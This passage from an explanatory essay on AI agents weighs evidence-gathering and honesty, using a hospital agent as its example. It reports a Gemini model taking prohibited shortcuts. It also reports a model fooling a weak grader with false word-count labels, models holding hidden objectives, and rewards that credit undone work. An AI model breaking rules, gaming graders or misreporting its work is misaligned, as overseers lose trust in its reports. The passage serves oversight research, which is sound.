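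Without training, agents can also check far more than necessary. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a judge had to decide whether every slide in a presentation had speaker's notes. GPT-5.4 asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict, while the trained judge looked for a single slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure. A hospital agent that reread each patient's entire history could delay urgent care. The hospital should require checks only for a short list of severe harms and set a time limit for the rest, after which the agent hands the case to a person.

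Neither experiment tested for strategic avoidance, because the agents lost nothing by learning which cup hid the object or that another agent had failed. They learned to gather evidence more sensibly, but they might behave differently if they could lose their reward because of what they found.

### Give agents a way to report, and verify the report

An agent may break a rule because it has no approved way to say that it is stuck. In a small follow-up experiment in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a Gemini model took a prohibited shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in 4 of 18 when it had an approved way to report an obstacle. A reminder of the policy worked equally well, though with so few runs, neither result is precise. In the main experiments, agents had usually opened the relevant policy, or another document that set the limit, before taking a shortcut, so making them read the rules would not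 have prevented most of those violations.

OpenAI has experimented with rewarding honesty separately from task performance. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model finishes a task and then writes a "confession", which is scored only for honesty, so admitting misconduct doesn't lower the task score. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool a weak grader by labeling sentences with the required word count even when the count was wrong. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting failures, but the confessions, which the same weak model graded, became nearly 100 percent accurate.

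*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes related work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. In both cases, the models reported something they had done or were trying to do, not a fact they had declined to learn.

A hospital agent that never opened the allergy page could honestly confess that it knew of no conflict. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer questions honestly and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. They also found that confessions fail more often when the model was genuinely confused. The hospital should therefore ask the agent whether it broke any rules and which checks it skipped, then compare the answers with a log that the agent can't edit. Developers should calculate training rewards from the same kind of log, because a reward based on a summary can give an agent credit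 for work it never did, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns.
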